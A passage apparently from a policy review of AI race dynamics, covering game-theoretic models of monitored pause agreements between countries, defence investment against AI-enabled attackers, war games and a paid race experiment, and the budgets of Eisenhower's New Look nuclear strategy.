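*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ months.

With *u* at 3.9 and δ at 0.132, the follower needs 12 months, although it was only six months behind when the leader stopped. In Gan's full model, research speeds up as compute grows and AI improves, and he chooses the inputs so that the result is also 12 months.

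If both countries pause, the visible gap between them stays fixed, but compute continues to double every six months. A follower that breaks out, or secretly resumes development, therefore has more compute the longer it has waited. It needs 8.61 months to catch up if it starts at month 12 of the pause, but only 5.74 if it starts at month 24. The response window, the time the leader has to act on a breakout before it becomes decisive, shrinks even while both countries keep to the pause.

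Gan assigns payoffs to four outcomes to find out when this makes an agreement impossible. Each country would get half of strategic control if both pause or both race, and all of it if it races while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

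| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and each get 1.0. With monitoring, a country that detects a breakout in time can restart its own programme, which leaves the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, because its expected payoff is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is what a country gets by not cheating.

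The amount of monitoring this requires depends on the length of the window. If inspectors average *m* findings per month, they catch a breakout within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). This probability reaches 32 percent when *m* × *w* is 0.383. A 12-month window therefore requires 0.032 findings per month, and a six-month window requires twice as many.

Each country must also find monitoring worth its cost. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 27*m*, where *m* is the number of findings per month, and a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race. Neither country will therefore accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month. Monitoring is both strong enough and cheap enough only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056 months, or 6.89 using unrounded figures. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9.

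| Month of pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost so much that both would rather race and get 1.0.

The required monitoring is weak because it only has to make cheating unattractive. A government that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To hold that success rate to 10 percent, a leader would need 0.19 findings per month at the start of the pause. At Gan's prices that would cost 5.2, more than three times what each country gains from the agreement. The agreement therefore depends on deterrence by punishment and offers little protection against a government that misjudges the odds or doesn't care about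 them.

### What moves the date

The result of month 18.9 depends on numbers that Gan chose. He says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also illustrative. The model is useful mainly for showing how the date changes with the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
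| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the leader's level of safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never holds |
| Countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

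The game covers Gan's 36-month pause only up to month 31.8, because a state that started cheating later could not catch up before the pause ended. Cooperation does not break down at that point.

Cheap monitoring matters most when the rivals are close. A follower with as much compute as the leader makes up a six-month lag in only 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at the original price. At half the price, an agreement requires a window of only 3.45 months, so the two countries could at least begin one.

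This is awkward for Plan A, because publishing research helps other countries reach the frontier, and Kokotajlo counts that as one of its aims. By the time of the long pause in 2035, the United States and China might be near equals. When two countries have the same capability, any secret advance immediately puts the one that cheats ahead. An agreement can then work only if a small lead, such as the six months in Gan's example, is not decisive.

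On the other hand, a cheat under Plan A would have only the chips that inspectors missed, while the secret programme in Gan's model runs on the follower's whole stock of compute. Research speed in that model rises with the square root of compute, so 1.5 percent of a country's chips would support research at about an eighth of full speed. This is one reason why the AI Futures Project gives a timescale of a decade and Gan gives one of months. The AI Futures Project also asks when a secret project could become decisive, whereas in Gan's main example a country loses as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier.

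Much of the result depends on that last assumption. If the follower breaks out at the start of the pause and the leader waits for the full 36 months, the follower passes the frozen frontier. The leader still finishes the takeoff period first, at month 39.6, because the follower's own research is slow and it loses the benefit of diffusion once it is ahead. The breakout would therefore achieve nothing if only finishing first counted.

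Plan A also addresses growing compute. In the interview, Kokotajlo warned that chips accumulate during a pause, so if the agreement collapsed, the countries could resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much compute. In that case, he wants them to destroy the data centres built after the agreement. Gan's clock would stop if the extra compute could never enter a secret programme. Destroying that compute after a breach would help less if the cheating country had already used it.

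The dates do not transfer directly between Gan's pause and Plan A's. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, whereas Plan A's begins at roughly the level where Gan's takeoff period ends. Plan A's pause is also two years longer.

### When more danger makes a pact harder

In Gan's game, a higher risk of catastrophe can make an agreement harder, because deterrence depends on the threat to restart. In the main example, a leader that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so the threat is credible.

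Gan then replaces the game's milder risks with those of the takeoff model, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would now prefer to keep waiting, since joining the race would probably destroy both countries. The rival knows this, so the prospect of detection doesn't deter it. The threat to race works only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from a pause that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

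The benefit of pausing also depends on what happens when the first country finishes. Gan's main case assumes that the other country's programme then stops being a danger, perhaps because the winner intervenes. Under that assumption, a mutual pause of 24 months lowers the global risk from 80 to 7 percent. If the other country's programme instead runs to completion, the risk after the same pause is 79 percent, because that country learns about safety more slowly. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also faced a joint hazard, but neither endangered the other after the race ended.

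### The cost of giving away secrets

The price of monitoring in Gan's model covers resources such as inspectors and equipment. He notes that it excludes the security cost that Coe and Vaynman describe. He assumes a price of 27 per unit, and cooperation fails even at the start of the pause if the price exceeds 47. The agreement therefore could not begin if each unit of monitoring also exposed secrets worth more than 20, about three-quarters of the assumed price.

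Besides its low hardware costs, Plan A therefore carries a risk that verification will leak sensitive information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists such leaks among the drawbacks of its own draft treaty.

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can narrow the range of deals that rival states would accept, even though it may also help by letting sensors and automated analysis replace inspectors inside a building. He imagines a deal in which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size. Software that is good at detecting undeclared runs is also good at extracting sensitive information from routine reports. A series of harmless-looking totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable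 a country's computing base is. The inspected country must also consider what a rival could learn by storing the data today and analysing it with future AI.

The effects reinforce one another. A country that fears what a rival might infer from its data hands over less of it, which leaves more doubt about whether the country is complying. Domestic opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand stricter proof, as they did in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Stricter proof requires more intrusive access, which revives the fear of spying.

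An invented example puts Daley's point into Gan's terms. Suppose monitoring costs 27 per unit in resources and 10 in lost secrets, for a total of 37, and the agreement would last until about month 9. A new analytic system halves the resource cost to 13.5 but raises the loss of secrets to 30. The total rises to 43.5, and the agreement would last only until about month 3.

It is unknown whether real tools would behave like this. Daley proposes designing them to reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected country check what they collected. He calls this "filterability" and regards it as unproven against a hostile state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that near-term research could reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns. Both reductions would make monitoring more worthwhile.

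Daley also assumes that both governments want some warning of each other's progress. A leading state that expects its advantage to become permanent does not want this warning and would have no reason to join any monitoring system.

### What states know about each other

Monitoring affects behaviour even without an agreement. Armstrong and his co-authors found that firms may take more risks when they learn that they are almost level. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study a similar question about international races in a model published in 2024. According to Gan, they examine how much safety countries choose under different information about national capabilities, and how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect the risk.

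Gan's game leaves out this uncertainty. Both governments know the size of the gap, and every finding by the inspectors is public and true. Real evidence would be less clear. A leader that restarted after a false alarm would begin the race the agreement was meant to prevent, while a leader that waited for proof would use up part of its window. Waiting two months would have the same effect as the two months of restarting time in the table, and would end cooperation at month 10.9. Gan says false findings and uncertain capabilities need a richer model.

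### Paying a rival with technology

A leader can also make restraint more attractive by sharing what it has. Plan A, for example, would make the AI systems trained under it available to everyone and give other countries that followed the rules data centres and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten argues that China has a further reason to accept, because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

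Gan does not model such payments, but they can be added to his game. If the leader would get 55 percent of control in a race, the follower gains less from cooperation than before, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. Suppose the leader then gives the follower benefits worth 0.2 for as long as both comply, which reduces its own gain by 0.2. The follower now has more to lose by cheating, and the leader still gains 1.36 from the agreement. The necessary window shrinks from 8.94 to 6.89 months, which restores the original end date of month 18.9. The leader gives up about 13 percent of its gain, and the agreement lasts eight months longer.

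The result assumes that the follower loses the benefits when it breaks out and cannot use them to break out faster. The result therefore depends heavily on what the leader shares. Access to finished AI services, running in data centres that the leader can switch off, comes close to meeting both conditions. Chips and research methods do not, because the follower keeps them. When Gan gives the follower more research ability of its own, so that diffusion supplies 41 percent of its initial progress instead of 81 percent, its initial catch-up time falls from 12 to 7.6 months and the agreement ends at month 2.5.

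Sharing safety research avoids much of this difficulty because, in Gan's model, safety knowledge does not speed up the development of more capable systems. If both countries do as much safety research as the leader, and can verify it, the mutual pause becomes safer and cheating becomes less tempting, while the catch-up time stays the same. Cooperation then lasts until month 25.5. In practice, a better way to control a system may also make it more useful, so safety and capabilities research are unlikely to be this separate.

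### When defence makes attack more rewarding

Countries that cannot agree to restrain themselves, or do not trust an agreement to last, can spend on defence. How much protection they get depends on how attackers respond. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a contest in which an attacker and an organisation defending its computer systems both invest in AI. Governments and the companies they rely on face the same kind of contest, although the defender in the model is not a state.

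Let *a* be the attacker's investment in AI and *d* the defender's. The probability of a breach is

*q* = *q*₀*h* / [*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + δ*ds*)]

where *q*₀ is the probability before either side uses AI and *s* measures how much useful information the defender's sensors provide. The attacker's AI has two effects. It makes attacks stronger, which raises *h*, and it wears down existing defences by learning to evade them, which lowers δ, the effectiveness of each unit of defence. (Bono's δ has nothing to do with Gan's.)

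The arms race ratio, *R*, compares how much one more unit of attack raises the probability of a breach with how much one more unit of defence lowers it. Below 1, the next unit does more for the defender. Above 1, it does more for the attacker. With *h*′ and δ′ for the rates at which *h* and δ change as the attacker invests,

*R* = *h*′(1 + δ*ds*)/(*h*δ*s*) + |δ′|*d*/δ.

Bono calls the second term the erosion premium. It is zero when the defender has deployed nothing, because there is nothing to erode, and it grows with every unit of defence. The first term also grows with *d*, so a defender that starts with an advantage can lose it by investing.

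Some invented values illustrate the size of the effect. *q*₀ is 20 percent, and *h*, δ and *s* all start at 1. The attacker's first small investment in AI strengthens attacks at a rate of 0.5 and erodes defences at a rate of 2. The last column scales the attacker's return on that investment so that it equals 100 when the defender has no AI.

| Defender's investment | Chance of a breach | Arms race ratio | Attacker's return |
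|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 11% | 3.0 | 185 |
| 3 | 6% | 8.0 | 138 |
| 6 | 3% | 15.5 | 92 |

The first unit of defence nearly doubles what the attacker gains by adopting AI. Further spending reduces that gain, and at six units the attacker gains less than it would against an undefended target. Without erosion, even the first unit would lower the attacker's gain. Bono finds that the attacker's best response also rises and then falls when erosion is moderate. If erosion is severe, the attacker keeps investing heavily and the contest settles at a high cost to both sides.

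Defence can be worth buying even when the ratio is high, because it lowers the chance of a breach in every row. These figures apply before the attacker adds AI of its own. An organisation that would lose $100 million in a breach should be willing to pay almost $9 million for the first unit of defence. The ratio leaves out prices. Multiplying it by the price of a unit of defence and dividing by the price of a unit of attack gives the cost-exchange ratio. At one unit of defence and equal prices, the defender must spend $3 to cancel $1 of attack. Costlow objects to judging missile defence by the cost-exchange ratio because it ignores the value of what the attacker would have damaged, and the same objection applies here.

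### Sharing warnings

Large organisations have many points of entry, such as email, cloud accounts and suppliers' software. If a fixed team of analysts divides its attention among them, each gets less protection as their number grows. Bono shows that the defender can make up for this by using evidence from one point of entry to detect attacks on the others.

Suppose the arms race ratio is 0.5 for a single point of entry when neither side has yet invested in AI. With ten unconnected points of entry, it rises to 5. If half of the information from each point helps protect the others, the ratio falls to 0.9. In the ideal case, where all of it helps, the ratio returns to 0.5 and the number of entry points no longer matters. Making better use of the same information can therefore achieve more than buying more defensive AI.

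Bono extends the argument to many defenders. An attacker that finds one bank well protected may turn to another, so part of each bank's spending on private defence diverts attacks to its neighbours, and together the banks may spend too much on it. Evidence of a campaign against many organisations protects all of them, but an organisation that shares it gets only part of the benefit, so they share too little. Bono bases this conclusion on the logic of public goods and does not derive it from his equations. His argument suggests that a country could spend heavily on defence and still underfund the part that would protect it best.

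Governments that share information about attacks face the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. A state that reports how it detected an attack may reveal which of its networks the attacker reached and what its sensors can pick up. Allies may accept that risk, but a rival could use the report to plan its next attack.

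## War games and experiments: what people do when placed in an AI race

The models of firms and states assume that each side knows its own interests and acts on them. War games and experiments let people decide instead. In a war game, a few players take the roles of governments or companies in a scenario, and a facilitator judges what each move achieves. An experiment has more players, fixed rules and only a few options, so researchers can count how often people choose each one.

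### Four teams, two actions a turn

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Games usually had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups. Five larger games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is widespread. At least 39 of the games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

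The four teams represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research between capability and safety. It can keep its actions or its research secret. All teams commit before they see one another's moves. A team that deploys the final system rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy, a single unsafe system makes the story end badly.

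In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever did, although many players knew the risks well. The rules may partly explain this, because several teams often reach the final system on the last turn, when a team that waits has no later turn to benefit from waiting. Some players stopped earlier, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a pause before reaching the final system often prevented a catastrophe.

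Company teams close to the final system tended to put most of their research into capability, then hurried to add safety work at the end or pressed governments to pay for it. Meanwhile, they told those governments how much safety mattered. One would expect this behaviour from Askell and colleagues' analysis of firms.

Defence also fared poorly in the games. Theft of research secrets or of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was among the most common events, and it often surprised teams that had not secured their systems in time. Players seldom gave priority to audits of the companies. These results are the games' closest evidence for the claim that racing leaves too little for monitoring and defence. But the rules allowed teams only two policy actions per turn, so protection had to compete with every other aim, whereas a real government can take more than two actions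 in two years.

The parties agreed to slow down or to build the final system jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. The games are weaker evidence about verification because they assume that it works. The facilitator made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into checking.

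In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, usually along national lines, with China and a Chinese company against the United States and an American one. Some attacks were digital and others military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved the ending. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, presents a formal model in which the United States and China also end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, relies on the threat of such sabotage to keep states from seeking dominance. The prospect of an attack did not stop the leaders in these games, although a team surprised by sabotage on the last turn has not had the warning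 that deterrence requires.

All of this rests on the memories of three people who designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most of their findings as "often" or "common" without giving a count. They also influenced events as facilitators, deciding on the spot, for example, whether a government succeeds in taking over a company. They made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and set up the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early. A race is therefore close to the default outcome, and the useful evidence is how players responded to it.

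Teams playing the Chinese government were usually steadier than teams playing the American side and at least as careful about safety. Most of these players were young, educated people from Europe and North America, so the finding reflects how they imagine China's leaders more than how those leaders would act.

### Advising a president

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants advise the US president during a crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present possible responses, and the group recommends one.

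The scenario closest to a race is Two Moonshots, which had been run six times when *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) described it. Participants first learn from US intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI itself and asks the government for direct support.

Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies. They also wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims by both China and the American company, and to find out quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a lasting advantage. They therefore asked for both speed and monitoring, but their recommendations do not show how much of one they would have given up for the other.

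Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured accelerating American progress or countering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with China. This matches the role of enmity (how bad it is to lose to a rival) in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. It also suggests that advisers given the same intelligence can assign different payoffs to the same outcomes.

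Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could destabilize the relationship with China. In a real crisis, a convincing but false claim of a breakthrough might therefore cause much of the damage that a true one would.

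Participants in other RAND exercises also asked for defensive measures. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, covers ten exercises with 119 participants on a scenario called Viral Uplift. Their proposals included monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, better surveillance for disease outbreaks and early warning systems. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants' priorities there were rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis.

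The three reports show that a scenario strongly influences what its players focus on. Players talk about capital and energy when they hear about a rival's moonshot, but ask for protection when they face an attack. Real governments have to pay for protection before anyone attacks, while a rival's progress is already in the news. An exercise that starts on the day of the crisis leaves out this earlier period, when defence is easy to postpone.

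The exercises are also limited as studies of races because everyone advises the same government. They record what people recommend, but not how a rival responds. RAND does not present them as forecasts. Girven, who co-wrote the Viral Uplift report, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

### A paid race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people online to play rival companies in pairs. Their main analysis covers 338 players. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each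 round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all their earnings, depending on the group. Playing Unsafe in half the rounds halved that chance. Players who tied faced the same risk, but the loser of a race faced none.

The first three columns of figures below give a player's expected points under these rules in a race of nine rounds, the average length. The last column shows how often players chose Unsafe from the second round on.

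| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a Safe rival | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

In the two riskier groups, both players would have gained from a binding agreement to play Safe. But a single Unsafe move carried little risk and won the whole prize if the rival never responded to it. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, which is over-investment in the main sense. Competition for the prize was enough to cause this. The hazard externality cannot explain it, because all the danger fell on the player who created it.

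Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, to affect their decisions. The data supported neither prediction. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a high enough hazard makes pacing the only stable choice. The two are only loosely comparable, because a disaster in the model ruins both firms, while in the experiment a player who was sure to lose could play Unsafe and collect the extra points at no risk.

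The higher figure in the 10 percent group is weak evidence that people respond to danger. The researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

### Matching the rival

The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's original predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Take a player who has just played Safe and who would choose Unsafe half the time if the rival had also played Safe. By their main estimate, that figure rises to about 65 percent if the rival played Unsafe. In a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout,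 it rises to only about 57 percent, and the difference narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, a player who was one step further ahead chose Unsafe with a probability of about 43 percent instead of 50. This effect is barely significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead chose it again slightly more often. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

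If people do match their rivals, one developer's shortcut can spread, and so can its restraint. Restraint in repeated games depends on this kind of response. The players had the information they needed to respond, because after each round their screens showed the rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk. This monitoring was free and more complete than what arms inspectors get, yet players still chose Unsafe most of the time.

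The experiment does not show that monitoring is useless. No group played without information about its rival, so the experiment cannot show whether that information increased or reduced Unsafe play, or settle the claim by Armstrong and his co-authors that firms take more risks when they know how they compare with their rivals. The players also had no agreement to verify. They could not talk to each other or make binding promises, and they could penalise a rival only by playing Unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring, commitment, liability and coordinated slowdown as subjects for later experiments.

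One paper describes direct evidence on technological races as limited. In the more general contest experiments it reviews, people often took greater risks when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took most of the reward. These findings support the idea that competition encourages risk, but few of the experiments let a risky choice both speed up a player's progress and build up danger over several rounds.

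### What the players stood to lose

The games may exaggerate how readily people would deploy an unsafe system in real life, because no player in any of these studies could lose a job, a company or a country. The prize in the online race was £2, and a team that deploys an unsafe system in Intelligence Rising loses only a roll of the dice.

Other differences make the games understate the pressure to race. Executives answer to investors who expect a return, and ministers may lose office if a rival country pulls ahead. Many of the Intelligence Rising players already worried about AI risk and had no investors to satisfy, yet they raced. Using real officials makes an exercise somewhat more realistic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that each put 15 to 20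 senior officials in the role of cabinet members, though these officials were not spending their own ministries' budgets.

Changing course was also unusually easy in the online race, where a player could switch from Unsafe to Safe in the next round and lose only points. A company that has borrowed money to build a data centre must keep paying for it whether or not its rival slows down.

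## Nuclear history: retaliation as a way to save money, 1953 to 1961

Unlike the players in the games and exercises, President Dwight Eisenhower had to fund his strategy. When he took office in January 1953, the United States was fighting in Korea and heading for a budget deficit of $9.4 billion that fiscal year. Under a policy called the New Look, his administration relied more on the threat of nuclear retaliation, partly because it cost less than keeping large armies around the edge of the Soviet bloc. The policy's budgets survive in detail, so they can show how much money a government saves when it replaces defence with deterrence by punishment, and what it still has to buy.

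### Solarium, Sequoia and NSC 162/2

Eisenhower thought that military spending could endanger the country. He believed that if the government demanded too much for too long, it would need economic controls that destroyed the freedom it was defending. He called the balance between this danger and the military threat the "Great Equation", according to *A New Look for National Security*, a chapter on how he made his national security policy.

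In May 1953 President Eisenhower approved a study called Project Solarium. Three teams each spent five weeks on a different strategy. Team A, under the diplomat George Kennan, defended containment, the existing policy of blocking Soviet expansion until the Soviet system decayed from within. Team B wanted to draw a line around the Soviet bloc and treat any Soviet military advance across it as the start of a general war, which the United States would fight with nuclear weapons. Team C proposed to roll back communist rule in Eastern Europe and elsewhere, which would cost the most and carry the greatest risk of war.

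Team B argued most directly for saving money through threats. It expected the prospect of general war to prevent smaller wars like the one in Korea, reducing both military costs and the risk of general war. Eisenhower kept containment but put more weight on nuclear weapons. He did not adopt Team B's proposal for a line that would automatically trigger general war if crossed.

The incoming Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, recommended a similar policy in a report that August. They wanted to prioritise protecting the continental United States and maintaining the power to retaliate, and to bring troops home from overseas. Their chairman, Admiral Arthur Radford, expected substantial savings. But most of the chiefs told the National Security Council that they would have recommended the same thing with unlimited money, because they thought American forces were overextended.

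In October the council argued over whether the cost of defence was a threat comparable to the Soviet Union. Some officials wanted to meet the Soviet threat whatever the price. Eisenhower settled the argument with a sentence that treated meeting the threat and limiting the cost as parts of the same problem. The resulting policy paper, NSC 162/2, called for enough strength to deter or counter Soviet aggression "at the lowest feasible cost" (National Security Council, 1953). If war came, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

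### Why a threat looked cheaper than a defence

In a speech on 12 January 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles publicly explained the policy, which became known as "massive retaliation". He promised "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Massive Retaliation* (2013) reprints extracts from the speech.

Dulles began with the attacker's freedom to choose where and how to fight. A country that wants to stop every attack where it happens must be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, in Asia and in Europe, with old weapons and new ones, while the attacker needs to prepare only for the attack it chooses. Retaliation removes that advantage because the same bombers threaten the attacker's homeland wherever it attacks.

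Suppose, to use invented figures, that a country has ten regions to protect and that defending each costs $5 billion a year, or $50 billion in total. If a bomber force costing $15 billion a year deters attacks on all ten, the country saves $35 billion a year. Protecting an eleventh region would add $5 billion to the cost of defence but almost nothing to the cost of retaliation.

The United States also had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. In a 2016 article for *Air Force Magazine*, the journalist Peter Grier gives 841 American warheads at the end of 1952 against an estimated 120 Soviet ones. But the Soviet Union could muster around 175 divisions in Europe and another 125 within a month, while the United States had 29 active divisions in all.

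The saving depends on two conditions. The attacker must believe the threat, and enough of the retaliatory force must survive to carry it out. Let *G* be what the attacker would gain, *L* the damage from full retaliation, *p* the chance that the defender orders it and *s* the share of the force that survives. The threat deters a calculating attacker when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *G*.

If *L* is 1,000 and the chance of retaliation is 50 percent, the attacker's expected loss is 500. Conquering Western Europe is worth only 100 to the attacker, so it does not attack. If the attacker wants only a border district worth 5, and thinks there is one chance in a thousand that anyone would start a nuclear war over it, the expected loss is 1 and the threat fails. The threat also fails if retaliation is certain but the attacker can destroy 95 percent of the bombers first, because the expected loss is then 50,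 less than the value of Western Europe. Most of the argument over the New Look was about the second and third cases.

### Where the money came from

Radford described the policy as fewer men and more powerful weapons, and a popular phrase for it was a "bigger bang for a buck". *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1953-1954* (Watson, 1998), the official history of the period, contains the figures in the table. Spending is for the fiscal years 1953 and 1956, and force levels are for the end of 1952 and the middle of 1956.

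| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total military spending | $43.9 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Army spending | $16.6 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Navy and Marine Corps spending | $11.6 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Air Force spending | $15.2 billion | $16.7 billion |
| People in uniform | 3.56 million | 2.81 million |
| People in the Army | 1.53 million | 1.03 million |
| Army divisions | 20 | 18 |
| Army antiaircraft battalions | 113 | 133 |
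| Air Force wings | 98 | 131 |

Total spending fell by 18 percent, and the fall in the Army's spending was almost as large as the fall in the total. By 1960 about 2.5 million people were in uniform. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The "New Look"* (2003) also gives this as the lowest number between the Korean War and the Vietnam build-up. Grier reports that defence spending fell more steeply as a share of GDP, from almost 14 percent in 1953 to 9.7 percent in 1956.

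Some of the saving came from the end of the fighting in Korea in July 1953 rather than from nuclear weapons. The Army's spending fell by almost half while it lost only two of its 20 divisions, which suggests that peace accounts for much of the saving. Watson allows that the New Look could be seen as an ordinary post-war retrenchment. Unlike in an ordinary retrenchment, though, the Air Force added wings while the Army shrank.

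Relying on nuclear retaliation held down the cost of competing with the Soviet Union, but spending did not return to its level before the Korean War. Fewer than 1.5 million people were in uniform on the eve of that war, and even the reduced force of 1960 was more than a million larger.

Eisenhower defended the ceilings himself. When the Army asked for more men in December 1954, he ordered the cuts planned for 1957 to take effect a year early. He restored 35,000 places after General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, appealed. Ridgway told Congress that the planned force levels followed from limits on men and money given to the chiefs at the start. His account is hard to reconcile with the chiefs' claim in August 1953 that money had not determined their advice.

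### The bill for warning

Continental air defence grew while the Army shrank. The council's reason, given in NSC 162/2, was that Soviet leaders might be tempted to launch a surprise attack if they believed it could destroy America's capacity to retaliate. Bombers on a runway are easy targets, so their crews needed enough warning to take off, which required radar far from the bases.

In July 1953 a committee of the council judged that existing defences could not prevent or seriously deter a Soviet attack. It wanted a radar line across southern Canada at once, with ships and aircraft extending it out to sea, and a second line farther north if that proved feasible. The committee put the cost of all its programmes at $34.9 billion by fiscal 1960, whereas continuing at the existing rate would have cost $25.8 billion. The difference, about $1.5 billion a year, is almost a fifth of the amount by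 which annual military spending fell between 1953 and 1956. A revised estimate in September was lower, but it left out the cost of running the equipment.

The Soviet Union announced a thermonuclear test that August, and the council approved the programme in September. The Air Force went from 21 air defence wings at the end of 1952 to 29 by mid-1955. Rivalry between the services slowed the work. The Navy and the Air Force both wanted to fly the radar aircraft over the oceans, and the Army thought the country needed 150 antiaircraft battalions, while the Air Force thought 110 were enough.

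The Joint Chiefs supported stronger defences but wanted to limit spending on them. They argued that an aggressor would fear America's power to strike back more than the quality of its defences, so spending on air defence should stop when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

The US government paid for warning because it made the favoured weapon usable and the government itself got most of the benefit, whereas competing AI companies are expected to underfund monitoring. The cuts fell instead on the forces for smaller wars. The New Look was supposed to include a reserve of troops at home that could move quickly to any trouble spot, but by the end of 1954 no such reserve existed. The Navy was cutting its amphibious ships until they could carry only one and a third divisions instead of two, and the Air Force had reduced its planned transport wings from 17 to 11.

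### Small provocations

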